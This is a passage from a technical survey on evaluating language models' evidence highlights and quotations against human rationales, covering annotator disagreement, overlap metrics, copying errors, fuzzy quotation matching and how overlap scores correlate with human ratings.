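The same person can also keep a label but change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had the same five people judge a hypothesis first against a written premise and later against the photograph that the premise described. The study compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 pairs the person kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 the person kept the label but gave a different reason. These people were not necessarily inconsistent, because the photograph provided new evidence.

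### Hard and soft highlights in hate speech detection

A majority vote discards the words that only a minority marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* tests whether models do better when training preserves this disagreement. It uses HateXplain, which has three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain, which has 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians and two expert annotators. The average IoU between annotators was apparently 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on HateBRXplain, though the paper prints HateBRXplain's name for both figures.

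The researchers built several versions of the human highlights:

- **Hard:** the words that reach a threshold of half the annotators.
- **Union:** every word that any annotator marked.
- **Random:** a random sample of words.
- **Full:** every word in the post.
- **Soft:** a weight for each word, based on the share of annotators who marked it.

In the soft version of the post above, "immigration" has a weight of 1, "illegal" 2/3 and "idiot" 1/3. The researchers combined soft highlights with soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label. Two of the three annotators labeled this post hate speech and one labeled it offensive.

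They trained two kinds of BERT classifier. One uses Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), the attention-training method of Eilertsen and colleagues. The other uses Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP), in which the model first learns to fill in hidden parts of the highlights and then learns to classify. For both, the words that receive the most attention count as the model's explanation.

The researchers scored these explanations with token-level F1, IoU-F1 and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC uses the attention weights directly, so it needs no cutoff. It is high when the words that people marked are near the top of the model's ranking. These are the main results, using the soft version with the highest token-level F1:

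| Model and training highlights | English F1 | English AUPRC | Portuguese F1 | Portuguese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRA, hard | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, soft | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |
| MRP, hard | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
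| MRP, soft | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

SRA ranked first in English with soft highlights and in Portuguese with hard ones. This would make sense if soft highlights help mainly when people disagree, since the English annotators disagreed much more. The paper's broader conclusion, that softer highlights score better on both kinds of metric, does not fit the Portuguese plausibility scores.

Even the English advantage is uncertain, because the researchers used a single random seed and tried several training objectives for soft highlights but only one for hard highlights with SRA. The objective mattered more than whether the highlights were soft or hard. With a different objective, SRA trained on soft highlights scored only 0.474 in English and 0.322 in Portuguese.

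The ranking also depended on the metric. In English, MRP with hard highlights was second to last of ten models on IoU-F1 but fourth on AUPRC, and the correlation between the two metrics across the ten models was 0.01. The highest IoU-F1 in English, 0.557, went to SRA trained on random words. The paper does not make clear whether those words came from the whole post or only from the words people had marked. If they came from the whole post, the result would suggest that a model can score high with little information about what people marked.

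The English models also seem to agree with the reference better than people agree with each other. If the IoU of 0.35 is an average over pairs of annotators, the average F1 between annotators is at most 0.52, compared with 0.681 for the best model. The model probably benefits from being scored against a combined reference, so its higher score does not show that it explains hate speech better than a person would.

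Five people rated the plausibility of one soft SRA model's highlights on 40 English posts, using a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the highlights closely matched what a person would select. The paper reports low agreement between the raters but gives the ratings for only two posts. On one, four raters gave a 4 and one gave a 3, even though the model had highlighted words such as "if", "do" and "who". On the other, a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Two posts are too few to show whether the ratings correlated with F1.

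### Scoring a model against several people

For the HateXplain post above, SRA with hard highlights marked exactly the six majority words. A soft version marked all nine words that anyone had marked. *Disagreeing Rationales* takes this as a sign that soft training captures the diversity of human highlights better. Whether the score reflects that depends on the reference:

| Human reference | Hard model, six words | Soft model, nine words |
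|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Each annotator, averaged | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Soft weights | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Best-matching annotator | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Union | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Averaging over the annotators gives every person equal influence, including those in the minority, but no model can score 1 when people disagree. The maximum score is 0.87 for this post and varies between texts, so a low average may come from a weak model or from disagreement among annotators.

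Soft weights preserve how many annotators marked each word. The row above uses a version of F1 that counts each shared word by its weight. This gives the same result as pooling the three annotators' counts, so it adds little beyond an average over separate references.

Soft weights also lose information about which words belong together. If one person marks "dull plot" and another marks "wooden acting", all four words have a weight of 1/2. The weights would be the same if one person had marked "dull" and "acting" and the other "plot" and "wooden", though those pairs make little sense as evidence. A low weight may also reflect a careless click or a thoughtful minority view.

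Soft labels avoid forcing a single answer on annotators who disagree, but they make the highlights harder to interpret. The annotator who marked "idiot" was the one who called the post offensive instead of hateful, so averaging the three highlights mixes evidence for two different labels.

A model that cites only "dull plot" scores 1 against the best-matching annotator, but a model that cites both "dull plot" and "wooden acting" scores only 0.67, losing points for giving two good reasons. Scoring against the union would give the second model full marks but penalise the first for giving only one reason. *LiTEx* also uses the best match for free text, comparing each model-written explanation with all the human ones and keeping the highest score.

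Best-match scoring also favours a model that happens to match a careless annotator, and it raises the human score that models are compared with. For the HateXplain post, annotators average 0.84 with their best match among the other two, but 0.75 over all pairs. A model's best-match score on that post should be compared with 0.84.

None of these methods can distinguish between two people who mark the same words for different reasons, as in the tank top example. That requires written explanations, and someone has to decide which of them are valid. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes how VariErr's four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for the labels they had chosen, and then each judged whether every explanation plausibly supported its label. Researchers can use these 7,732 judgements to remove mistakes from the set of references while keeping reasons that are valid but unusual.

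## How closely language models' quotations match human highlights

Language models can agree with a person's highlights more closely than another person does. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) gave the same task to people and to 16 models. Two models matched one set of human highlights better than the other human set did.

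### Evidence for Czech and Slovak claims

Jarolím and colleagues collected 186 pairs of a claim and a relevant text, with claims from comments under online news articles. For each pair, two of eight paid annotators marked the evidence, one in a custom-built tool and the other in Label Studio, a general annotation program. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark the "minimal" portion of text that supports or refutes the claim, and the part that most convinced them.

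The models were all open-weight and had between 4 billion and 685 billion parameters. They were prompted to copy the shortest spans that directly support the claim, character for character, including any errors in the original.

Before scoring, Jarolím and colleagues removed stop words from both the models' quotations and the human highlights. Their list includes the Czech words for "no" (*ne*) and "is not" (*není*), but removing these probably does limited harm, because Czech usually negates a verb with a prefix, which stop-word removal leaves in place.

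They then paired the model's spans with the person's and calculated F1 for each pair. To choose the pairs they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total when each span can be used only once. Suppose eight words remain after the stop words are gone. The person marked words 1–6 as one span and words 7–8 as another, and the model cites words 3–8 and words 1–2. These are the F1 scores for the possible pairs:

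| | Model: words 3–8 | Model: words 1–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person: words 1–6 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Person: words 7–8 | 0.50 | 0 |

Taking the best pair first gives 0.67, but the two remaining spans share no tokens, so the total is 0.67. The other pairing gives 0.50 twice, for a total of 1.00. To find it, the algorithm subtracts each F1 from 1, so the best pairing has the lowest total. It then subtracts the lowest value in each row from the whole row, and does the same for the columns. Every complete pairing uses each row and column once, so these subtractions reduce every total equally and the best pairing stays the same. Here they produce zeros in both cells that held 0.50, and those cells form a complete pairing. Larger tables can need further rounds of adjustment.

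The score for the text is the average F1 of the chosen pairs, 0.50 in this case. Ordinary token-level F1 would be 1.00, because both sides selected the same eight words and only divided them differently.

The pairing can also raise a score. If the person marked three spans of equal length and the model cites one of them exactly, the single pair has an F1 of 1.00, whereas ordinary F1 is 0.50. Jarolím and colleagues wanted this because they had not asked anyone to mark all the evidence. But the pairing also does not penalize surplus quotations, and each extra one is another chance of a good match. For both reasons, their scores are not comparable with the ERASER figures.

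The two sets of human highlights had an average F1 of 48 on a scale from 0 to 100 (the paper's conclusion gives 47). Against the Label Studio highlights, Qwen3-14B reached 56 and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 reached 55. The larger models, the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, did no better than medium-sized ones.

Three simple baselines scored below 18. The first marked words in the text that also appear in the claim, the second marked words that appear in the annotators' search queries, and the third picked random spans that matched a person's highlights in number and length. About 30% of what the first two marked was also in the human highlights, but they missed most of the highlighted text. The models were therefore doing much more than matching words from the claim.

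### Why a model can score above the human figure

The F1 of 56 means that Qwen3-14B's quotations matched the Label Studio annotators' highlights more closely than the custom-tool users' highlights did. It does not show that the model found better evidence, because F1 only measures overlap with the annotator's selection. A model loses points for citing a more convincing passage that the annotator did not select.

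A model can also score higher than humans do with each other by leaving out individuals' unusual choices, as a model that matches a majority vote does. If two people each mark ten words and share five, their F1 is 0.50, but a model that cites only the shared five scores 0.67 with each of them.

All 16 models agreed more with the highlights made in Label Studio than with those made in the custom tool. Jarolím and colleagues suspect that the two tools led to different annotation styles or different amounts of marked text, but they leave the question open. If the custom-tool highlights are unusual, they lower the human figure of 48 without affecting a model's score against Label Studio. Averaging each model's scores against both sets would make the comparison fairer.

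The figures also cover different items, because Jarolím and colleagues could compare the human highlights on all 186 pairs but scored a model only where its output was valid.

### When models miscopy the text

Annotators highlighted words on the screen, so their selections were always in the text, but the models had to write the words out again and often got them wrong. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest share of invalid outputs, at 61.8% (115 of 186 pairs). It has about 47 billion parameters in total, more than most of the models tested, although Jarolím and colleagues attribute its result to its small size. Size did not reliably predict invalid outputs in other cases either. Llama-3.1-8B failed about as often as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and the largest gpt-oss model did unexpectedly badly.

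Leaving out the failures can favour the model that fails more, as Jarolím and colleagues acknowledge, because failures may be concentrated in difficult texts. Take two hypothetical models and 100 texts, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Model A miscopies its evidence in every hard text, while model B always copies correctly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 60 easy texts | 0.60 | 0.65 |
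| F1 on the 40 hard texts | none valid | 0.40 |
| Average over each model's valid outputs | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average over texts where both are valid | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Average with failures scored as 0 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Model A is worse on both kinds of text, but it ranks first if each model is scored only on its own valid outputs. If failures count as 0, model B is well ahead. Counting failures this way could also easily reverse the comparison with people, because a model with an F1 of 56 on its valid outputs drops below 48 if it fails on more than about 14% of the texts.

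Whether a quotation that software cannfind in the source should score 0 depends on the researcher's purpose. If the software has to display the quotation in its original place, the quotation is useless and 0 is fair. But if the researcher wants to know whether the model chose the same evidence as a person, 0 is far too low for a quotation that failed to match only because of a missing space. Reporting the failure rate next to both averages would let readers decide.

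### Accepting a quotation that is almost right

The strictest option is to reject every quotation that does not appear word for word in the text. This has a large effect when one bad quotation invalidates a whole answer. In *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026), a language model explains a predicted medical outcome with five quotations from the patient's record, and the explanation passes only if all five quotations and their source labels are valid. When GPT-4o-mini received the full record to predict mortality, 24.9% of its explanations passed. When it received a short list of preselected excerpts instead, 72.9% passed. If errors were independent, these rates would correspond to about 76% and 94% of individual quotations being valid.

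Li and colleagues do not require exact copies, so these figures already include some tolerance. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Normalise the quotation and the source, so that equivalent Unicode characters, repeated spaces, line breaks and capital letters make no difference.
2. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and check each part separately.
3. Slide the shorter string along the longer one. At each position, find the longest sequence of characters that the two have in common in the same order, allowing gaps, and divide its length by the length of the shorter string. The highest result, multiplied by 100, is the score.
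4. Accept the quotation if the score is at least 90. For a quotation with an ellipsis, the lowest-scoring part has to reach 90.

Normalising is fairly safe, because line breaks and capitals rarely change the meaning. The threshold is riskier, since it counts characters without regard to what they mean. Here are three invented copying errors, with scores calculated from the published formula:

| Source | Quotation | Score | Accepted? |
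|---|---|---|---|
| It was raining, so she took an umbrella | she took her umbrella | 86 | No |
| Patient has no family history of ADHD | Patient has family history of ADHD | 91 | Yes |
| Creatinine on admission was 3.8 | Creatinine on admission was 8.8 | 97 | Yes |

The harmless error fails, while the two that change a medical fact pass. Longer quotations have more room for such errors. A model can drop the word "not" from any quotation of 40 characters or more and still score at least 90.

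Splitting a quotation at an ellipsis has a similar weakness. Each part has to occur in the source, but the procedure does not check how far apart the parts are or whether they belong to the same statement. Models also join separate passages without an ellipsis. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that GPT-5 joined sentences that were not adjacent when asked for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage.

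Token-level F1 can therefore give a model credit for words it did not write. When the software matches the model's quotation, "Creatinine on admission was 8.8", to the record, it marks the record's original words, which give the value as 3.8. If the person highlighted the same phrase, F1 is 1.00. That is reasonable for judging which passage the model cited, but a reader who sees only the score will not learn that the quotation was wrong.

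### Preventing copying errors

Researchers can also restrict the model's output, as Semin and colleagues did by allowing only text that continues a span of the input. The software can then always find the quotation, but the quotation may still end in the wrong place.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of copying error. A model may drift, replacing a word in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative, or it may overrun, continuing to copy after the passage should have ended. An overrun passes every string check because the extra words are also in the source, and it shows up only as lower precision against the human highlight.

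CopyGen leaves the model unchanged and adds small trained components that control copying. It first checks whether the last few tokens the model wrote also occur in sequence in the source. If enough of them do, one component determines whether to start copying and another proposes how many source tokens to copy. CopyGen then checks the proposed tokens in order. For each one, it computes the margin between the model's score for the source token and its score for the best alternative, then adjusts that margin with a learned correction. Copying stops at the first token whose adjusted margin is too small.

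The correction works because errors tend to occur when the next source token and the best alternative have similar scores. In a drift, the correct token usually scores slightly below the best alternative, and in an overrun, the next source token scores slightly above it. CopyGen raised the share of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of text.

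If sentences are numbered, models can cite evidence without copying it. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggerated scientific claims, models selected evidence by giving sentence numbers. But this method limits them to whole sentences, which lowers F1 when the person highlighted only a few words.

### Reviews, news articles and climate claims

Copying errors aside, agreement depends heavily on the task. Brandl and Eberle first posted their comparison in 2024 and have since revised it. The revised version covers Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured agreement with kappa instead of F1 because it corrects for chance:

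| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa between model and human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | 21 | mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
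| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

The reviews are single sentences that usually contain an obvious word of praise or criticism. Agreement was sometimes lower on the Danish and Italian translations, at about 0.3 for Mistral in both languages and for Gemma in Danish. Brandl and Eberle note that the models had probably seen the English reviews in training.

The four rows for forced-labour news articles show that length is not the only difficulty. The articles are similar, but evidence of overtime tends to contain words such as "hours" and "day", and evidence of violence contains words such as "sexual" and "abuse". A description of someone's life can imply vulnerability without containing an obvious word to mark.

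Three annotators read 104 climate claims, each paired with five Wikipedia statements, and marked what supported or contradicted the claim. Their average kappa with one another was 0.36. Gemma scored highest among the models, at 0.24, and the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. The human and model figures are not directly comparable, because Brandl and Eberle scored each model against the annotators' combined highlights, and only on statements that the model had classified correctly. Both choices probably help the models, but they still scored below the human figure.

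Low human agreement explains part of the result on climate claims but cannot explain much of the result on forced labour. Two annotators who both marked 100 of the forced labour articles had an IoU of 0.73, which corresponds to an F1 of up to 0.84. Kappa and F1 are close in long articles with few highlighted words, so the scores can be compared, and the models scored far below the annotators.

The prompts may account for some of the differences between tasks. For the reviews, Brandl and Eberle asked for a limited number of individual words. For the articles, they asked for "the parts of the text" that show evidence and set no limit on length.

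Brandl and Eberle asked a model for evidence from a forced-labour article only if it had classified the article correctly, so their averages also leave out difficult items, much as Jarolím and colleagues left out failed copies. Gemma had among the highest agreement with people on these articles but was the worst of the four models at classifying the first two indicators. Its average therefore covers a different set of articles from Llama's, possibly an easier one.

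### Relevant passages in long documents

The largest of these comparisons uses Wikipedia articles. For the INEX project on document search, assessors had read articles returned for a query and highlighted "all, and only, relevant text". Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, gave models the same job on 4,858 relevant articles from the 2009 collection and 5,471 from 2010. Each prompt contained six worked examples. These are the F1 scores across three different sets of examples:

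| Model | 2009 collection | 2010 collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.58 |

Saha and colleagues apparently calculated these F1 scores from average precision and average recall, so the average of the individual articles' F1 scores is probably lower. They also report averages that give every query equal weight. For Llama on the 2010 collection, those F1 scores (0.45 to 0.53) are higher than the printed precision and recall allow (0.43 to 0.48), so at least some of those figures must be wrong.

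The models' scores are high compared with the kappas for news articles, partly because the models selected a lot of text. With one set of examples, Llama selected more than half of the article in 81% of cases on the 2009 collection. On the 2010 collection, again with one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini selected more text than the assessor had in 72% of cases, and its recall was 0.84 and its precision 0.53. Saha and colleagues do not report the F1 for selecting whole articles, which would show how much of the score comes from length alone.

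Precision was lowest where a small relevant passage sat in a long article, and it was also lower when the assessor had highlighted several separate passages. For GPT-4.1-mini on the 2009 collection, average precision fell from 0.62 with a single passage to 0.50 with several. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when models generated answers with citations. They reliably identified the right documents but were much worse at locating the exact evidence in them.

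To convert a model's output into positions in the article, Saha and colleagues found the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that occurs in the same order in both texts. They counted the output's remaining characters as possible paraphrase or invention. Of 14,574 outputs from GPT-4.1-mini on the 2009 collection, 70% had fewer than 10 such characters and 89% had fewer than 100. They concluded that invented text was not a significant concern, although the other 11% of outputs each had at least 100 unmatched characters.

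The true amount of invented text may be higher, because a subsequence can skip any number of characters. "It was an umbrella" is a subsequence of "It was raining, so she took an umbrella", so this method would find no invented text in it, although nothing in the premise supports it. Almost any short sentence is a subsequence of a long article. Li and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the quotation with one stretch of the source at a time. On the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 times that there was no relevant information, and Saha and colleagues say their evaluation does not penalise these answers.

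It is unclear how far an F1 of 0.67 is from human performance, because there was little information about how well the INEX assessors agreed with one another.

### Models released in 2026

There appear to be no published overlap scores against human highlights for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Tests of slightly older models show that the best ones now copy text reliably. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer clinical questions and support each claim with a verbatim quotation from medical guidelines. The last column also accepts differences in formatting and ellipses:

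| Model | Exact copies | Accepted after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% |

The rate also depends on the task. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers with citations, GPT-5.4 copied only 80% of its quotations exactly, mostly because it tended to shorten them with ellipses. Looser matching raised this to 95%. Mistral Small 4 copied 42% exactly. Most of the quotations that did not match differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases.

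An exact quotation may still be incomplete evidence. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, according to a model judge that agreed well with two human annotators. In one case, Opus wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but it quoted a recommendation for aspirin that didn't include when to start. Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the model had read. Compared with a human highlight that included all the evidence for the claim, such a quotation would have high precision and low recall.

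For overlap with human highlights, the most recent figures come from open-weight models. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, marked the text that answers a search query in 100 passages from research papers on language processing. Only 47 of the passages contained anything relevant. These are the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Precision | Recall | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
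| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, prompt for longer passages | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, prompt for longer passages | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Small trained classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |

The two Mistral rows have almost the same F1, although with one prompt the model selected much more of the text that people had marked and also much more that they had not. The classifier has only 150 million parameters and learned from Qwen's selections, yet it scored higher than Qwen, mainly because it selected nothing in 60 of the 100 passages and so avoided many of the errors that the language models made in irrelevant ones. Recski and colleagues also seem to have chosen the classifier's cutoff by comparing scores on the same 100 passages, which gives it an advantage. They did not measure how well their annotators agreed,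 so these scores cannot be compared with agreement between people.

In studies that measured both, models usually agreed with people no better than people agreed with one another. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared highlights of translation errors and found that people agreed with one another significantly better than four language models agreed with them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between models and skilled annotators on translation errors, propaganda techniques and mistakes in text generated from data. But the models made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers, so their lower agreement with people did not mean their annotations were worse.

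## Whether overlap tracks people's ratings of explanations

The direct way to measure plausibility is to ask people how convincing they find an explanation. Few researchers have compared these ratings with overlap, and the correlations they found range from fairly strong to almost zero.

### The best evidence for the proxy

The highest correlation comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who checked their span agreement score against human ratings. They recruited three bilingual raters per language and drew 100 explanations at random for each condition. Raters saw the input, the model's label and its written explanation. They then answered the question "How convincing is this explanation as a justification of the predicted label?" on a five-point scale. These are the Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between the average rating and span agreement:

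| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.71 |
| FEVER | 0.66 |
| HateXplain | 0.60 |
| All tasks | 0.67 |

Banerjee and colleagues describe the 0.67 as moderate in their introduction and as strong in an appendix. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.67 means that the explanation with the higher overlap in a random pair also has the higher rating about 74% of the time. That would make overlap a crude but usable guide to ratings. The 0.67 is also more than twice the best overall correlation in *e-ViL*.

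Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the ratings support using span agreement as a proxy for plausibility, but not as a complete substitute for human evaluation.

### Ratings of one text, overlap of another

Span agreement scores the model's quotations, but the raters never saw those and rated its written explanation instead. Either can be good when the other is poor. In the Cairo example, span agreement was low, but the model explained that the context explicitly names Cairo as Egypt's capital, which most people would probably find convincing.

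A written explanation can also persuade people by itself. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people read a model-written argument for an answer to a question, against it, or both, and the arguments swayed their ratings of how plausible the answer was.

Span agreement and ratings could still correlate if they have a common cause, most obviously a wrong label. When the model chooses the wrong label, it tends to quote words that are not in the human rationale, and its written explanation supports a wrong answer. The two models chose the wrong label for 15% to 35% of the items, depending on the task, language and condition.

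Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label lowers both overlap and rating by two standard deviations. The correlation between overlap and rating would then be about 0.43, even if the two were unrelated within the correctly labelled items and within the wrongly labelled ones. The correlation would only show that overlap is lower for wrong answers, which a researcher with the correct labels can identify without it. Banerjee and colleagues could test this by calculating the correlation for correctly labelled items only, but they do not report it.

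They also pooled the conditions, although the purpose of their study was to compare them. Here is an invented example with two inputs, each explained once in Hindi and once in English:

| Input | Hindi: overlap | Hindi: rating | English: overlap | English: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80 | 4.8 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 2.4 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 3.3 |

Across the four explanations, overlap and rating have a Spearman correlation of 0.60, because both are high for the easy input and low for the hard one. But on each input, the English explanation has the higher overlap and the lower rating. A researcher who used overlap to decide which language people find more convincing would wrongly choose English.

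Banerjee and colleagues claim that English explanations are more plausible than native-language ones. They had people rate explanations from every condition, so they could have tested this directly by comparing the average ratings of the two. Because they report only the correlations, the claim still depends on span agreement.

### The lower correlation for hate speech

HateXplain has the lowest correlation, although it is the only one of the three datasets whose human rationales are highlights. If text-matching errors were the main reason overlap and ratings diverge, HateXplain should have the highest correlation. This suggests that other problems matter more, but the result has several possible explanations.

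One possible explanation for the difference between the e-SNLI and HateXplain correlations is chance. If 100 explanations per condition means 300 in total, each task has about 100. The 95% confidence intervals are then roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for e-SNLI and 0.46 to 0.71 for HateXplain, so the true correlations might not differ. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.60 from one of 0.70 takes about 500 explanations per task.

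The highlights were also transferred from the English posts to the translations, which introduces errors. The prompt requires at least one quotation even for normal posts, where annotators did not have to highlight anything. If the researchers kept posts without highlights, the model scored 0 on them however convincing its explanation was.

Hate speech is also a subjective topic. The people who rated highlights for *Disagreeing Rationales* agreed little with one another, and inconsistent ratings correlate less with any score.

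The written explanation may also hide gaps in the quoted evidence. In one Chinese example, the model quoted a slur when explaining itself in Chinese but left it out when explaining itself in English, and span agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.40. The English explanation was that the text calls a group trash and demands its removal from the city. A rater who sees only that explanation has little reason to give it a low rating.

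### Question-answering systems rated by crowd workers

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) found a much weaker relation. The study used HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and selects the sentences that support its answer. HotpotQA compares these sentences with the ones people selected, using an F1 that counts sentences instead of tokens.

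Seventy-five crowd workers rated ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones. Each worker saw 25 questions answered by a single system, so every system had five raters. For each question, workers rated on a seven-point scale whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They then filled in a questionnaire about the system's usability.

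Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. These are Kendall correlations, which are roughly the share of system pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Using the published averages for the ten real systems, the correlation of sentence F1 with each rating is:

| Rating | Kendall correlation with sentence F1 |
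|---|---|
| Helps decide if the answer is correct | 0.03 |
| Helps understand how the model reached the answer | 0.37 |
| Usability of the system | 0.55 |

The usability questions are about the whole system, including its answers, so the highest of these correlations is the least informative about explanations.

The artificial systems are more revealing, because Schuff and colleagues built them by combining correct or random answers with different sets of sentences:

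| Answer | Sentences shown | Sentence F1 | Helps decide (1–7) | Helps understand (1–7) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Selected by people | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| Correct | All sentences in the context | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Correct | Random | 0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Random | Selected by people | 1.00 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Random | Random | 0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |

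Overlap separates good evidence from irrelevant evidence. When the answers were correct, replacing the sentences people had selected with random ones lowered both explanation ratings by almost four points.

But explanations with perfect overlap did not always get good ratings. When the answer was random, the human-selected sentences still helped people decide whether it was correct, presumably because people could see that it was wrong, but did not help them understand how the model had reached it. F1 is 1.00 in both cases, so it cannot predict both ratings.

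### How much length matters to readers

Showing people the whole context instead of the human selection lowered F1 from 1.00 to 0.12, but reduced the first rating by only 0.6 points and the second by 1.1. The workers received about 41 sentences instead of two or three, and spent 75 seconds per question instead of 41. They rated the whole-context system 2.5 points more usable, but a gap that small between two groups of five people is probably noise.

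Readers may mind missing evidence more than surplus evidence. People selected 2.4 sentences per question on average. A system called IRC selected 2.9 and tied for the highest rating for helping people decide, 6.3. DecompRC selected only 1.4 and had the lowest rating of the real systems, 4.8. F1 penalises surplus and missing evidence equally, so it is the wrong way to average precision and recall if readers mainly object to missing evidence. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two systems, which also differ in other ways.

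Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, a method that groups measures that rise and fall together. The numbers of sentences and words formed one group, sentence F1 and other overlap scores formed a second, and the ratings of the explanations were in a third. This suggests that ratings did not simply rise or fall with the length of the explanation. But nearly all the real systems showed people between 52 and 58 words, so the analysis included little variation in length.

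### When the score becomes a target

The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines answer overlap with supporting-sentence overlap. Schuff and colleagues calculated the correlation between joint F1 and the human ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, then moved the window forward in time. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak, and some became negative.

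They attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. A developer who wants a higher rank can learn the habits of the HotpotQA annotators, such as how many sentences they usually select, without making explanations more useful to readers.

The decline could also have occurred without anyone optimising for the score, because later systems tend to have similar scores, and similar systems are hard to rank correctly with five raters each. Each window contains very few of the ten real systems, so there is too little data to distinguish the two explanations.

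The exact correlations probably do not hold for current language models. The systems date from 2022 or earlier, and they selected whole sentences, which guarantees readable evidence in a way that selecting single words does not. People's ratings should still depend on the answer and on the question they are asked, and an overlap score includes neither.

### Ratings of the highlighted words themselves

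*UNIREX* (2021) reports a smaller rating study that is closer to token-level F1. Five people rated highlights on 50 sentences from film reviews. They saw the sentence, the highlighted words and the model's predicted label, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlight fitted the prediction. Every method highlighted as many words per sentence as the human highlight contained, so length could not affect the ratings.

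| Source of the highlight | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, with a separate model for choosing words | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 3.64 |
| UNIREX, with importance scores | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 2.97 |

For most of the methods, higher overlap went with higher ratings. The exception was A2R+P, which had high token-level F1 but the lowest rating. It had learned from human highlights to pick words that support the correct label, but it often predicted the wrong label. Raters then saw praise given as the reason for a negative prediction.

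This is direct evidence that overlap and plausibility can diverge when the model's labels are wrong. Reports of token-level F1 should therefore include the model's accuracy or a separate figure for the items it labelled correctly. The differences between the other methods are less certain because the raters agreed only slightly with one another (a kappa of 0.16).

### Legal experts and human-rights cases

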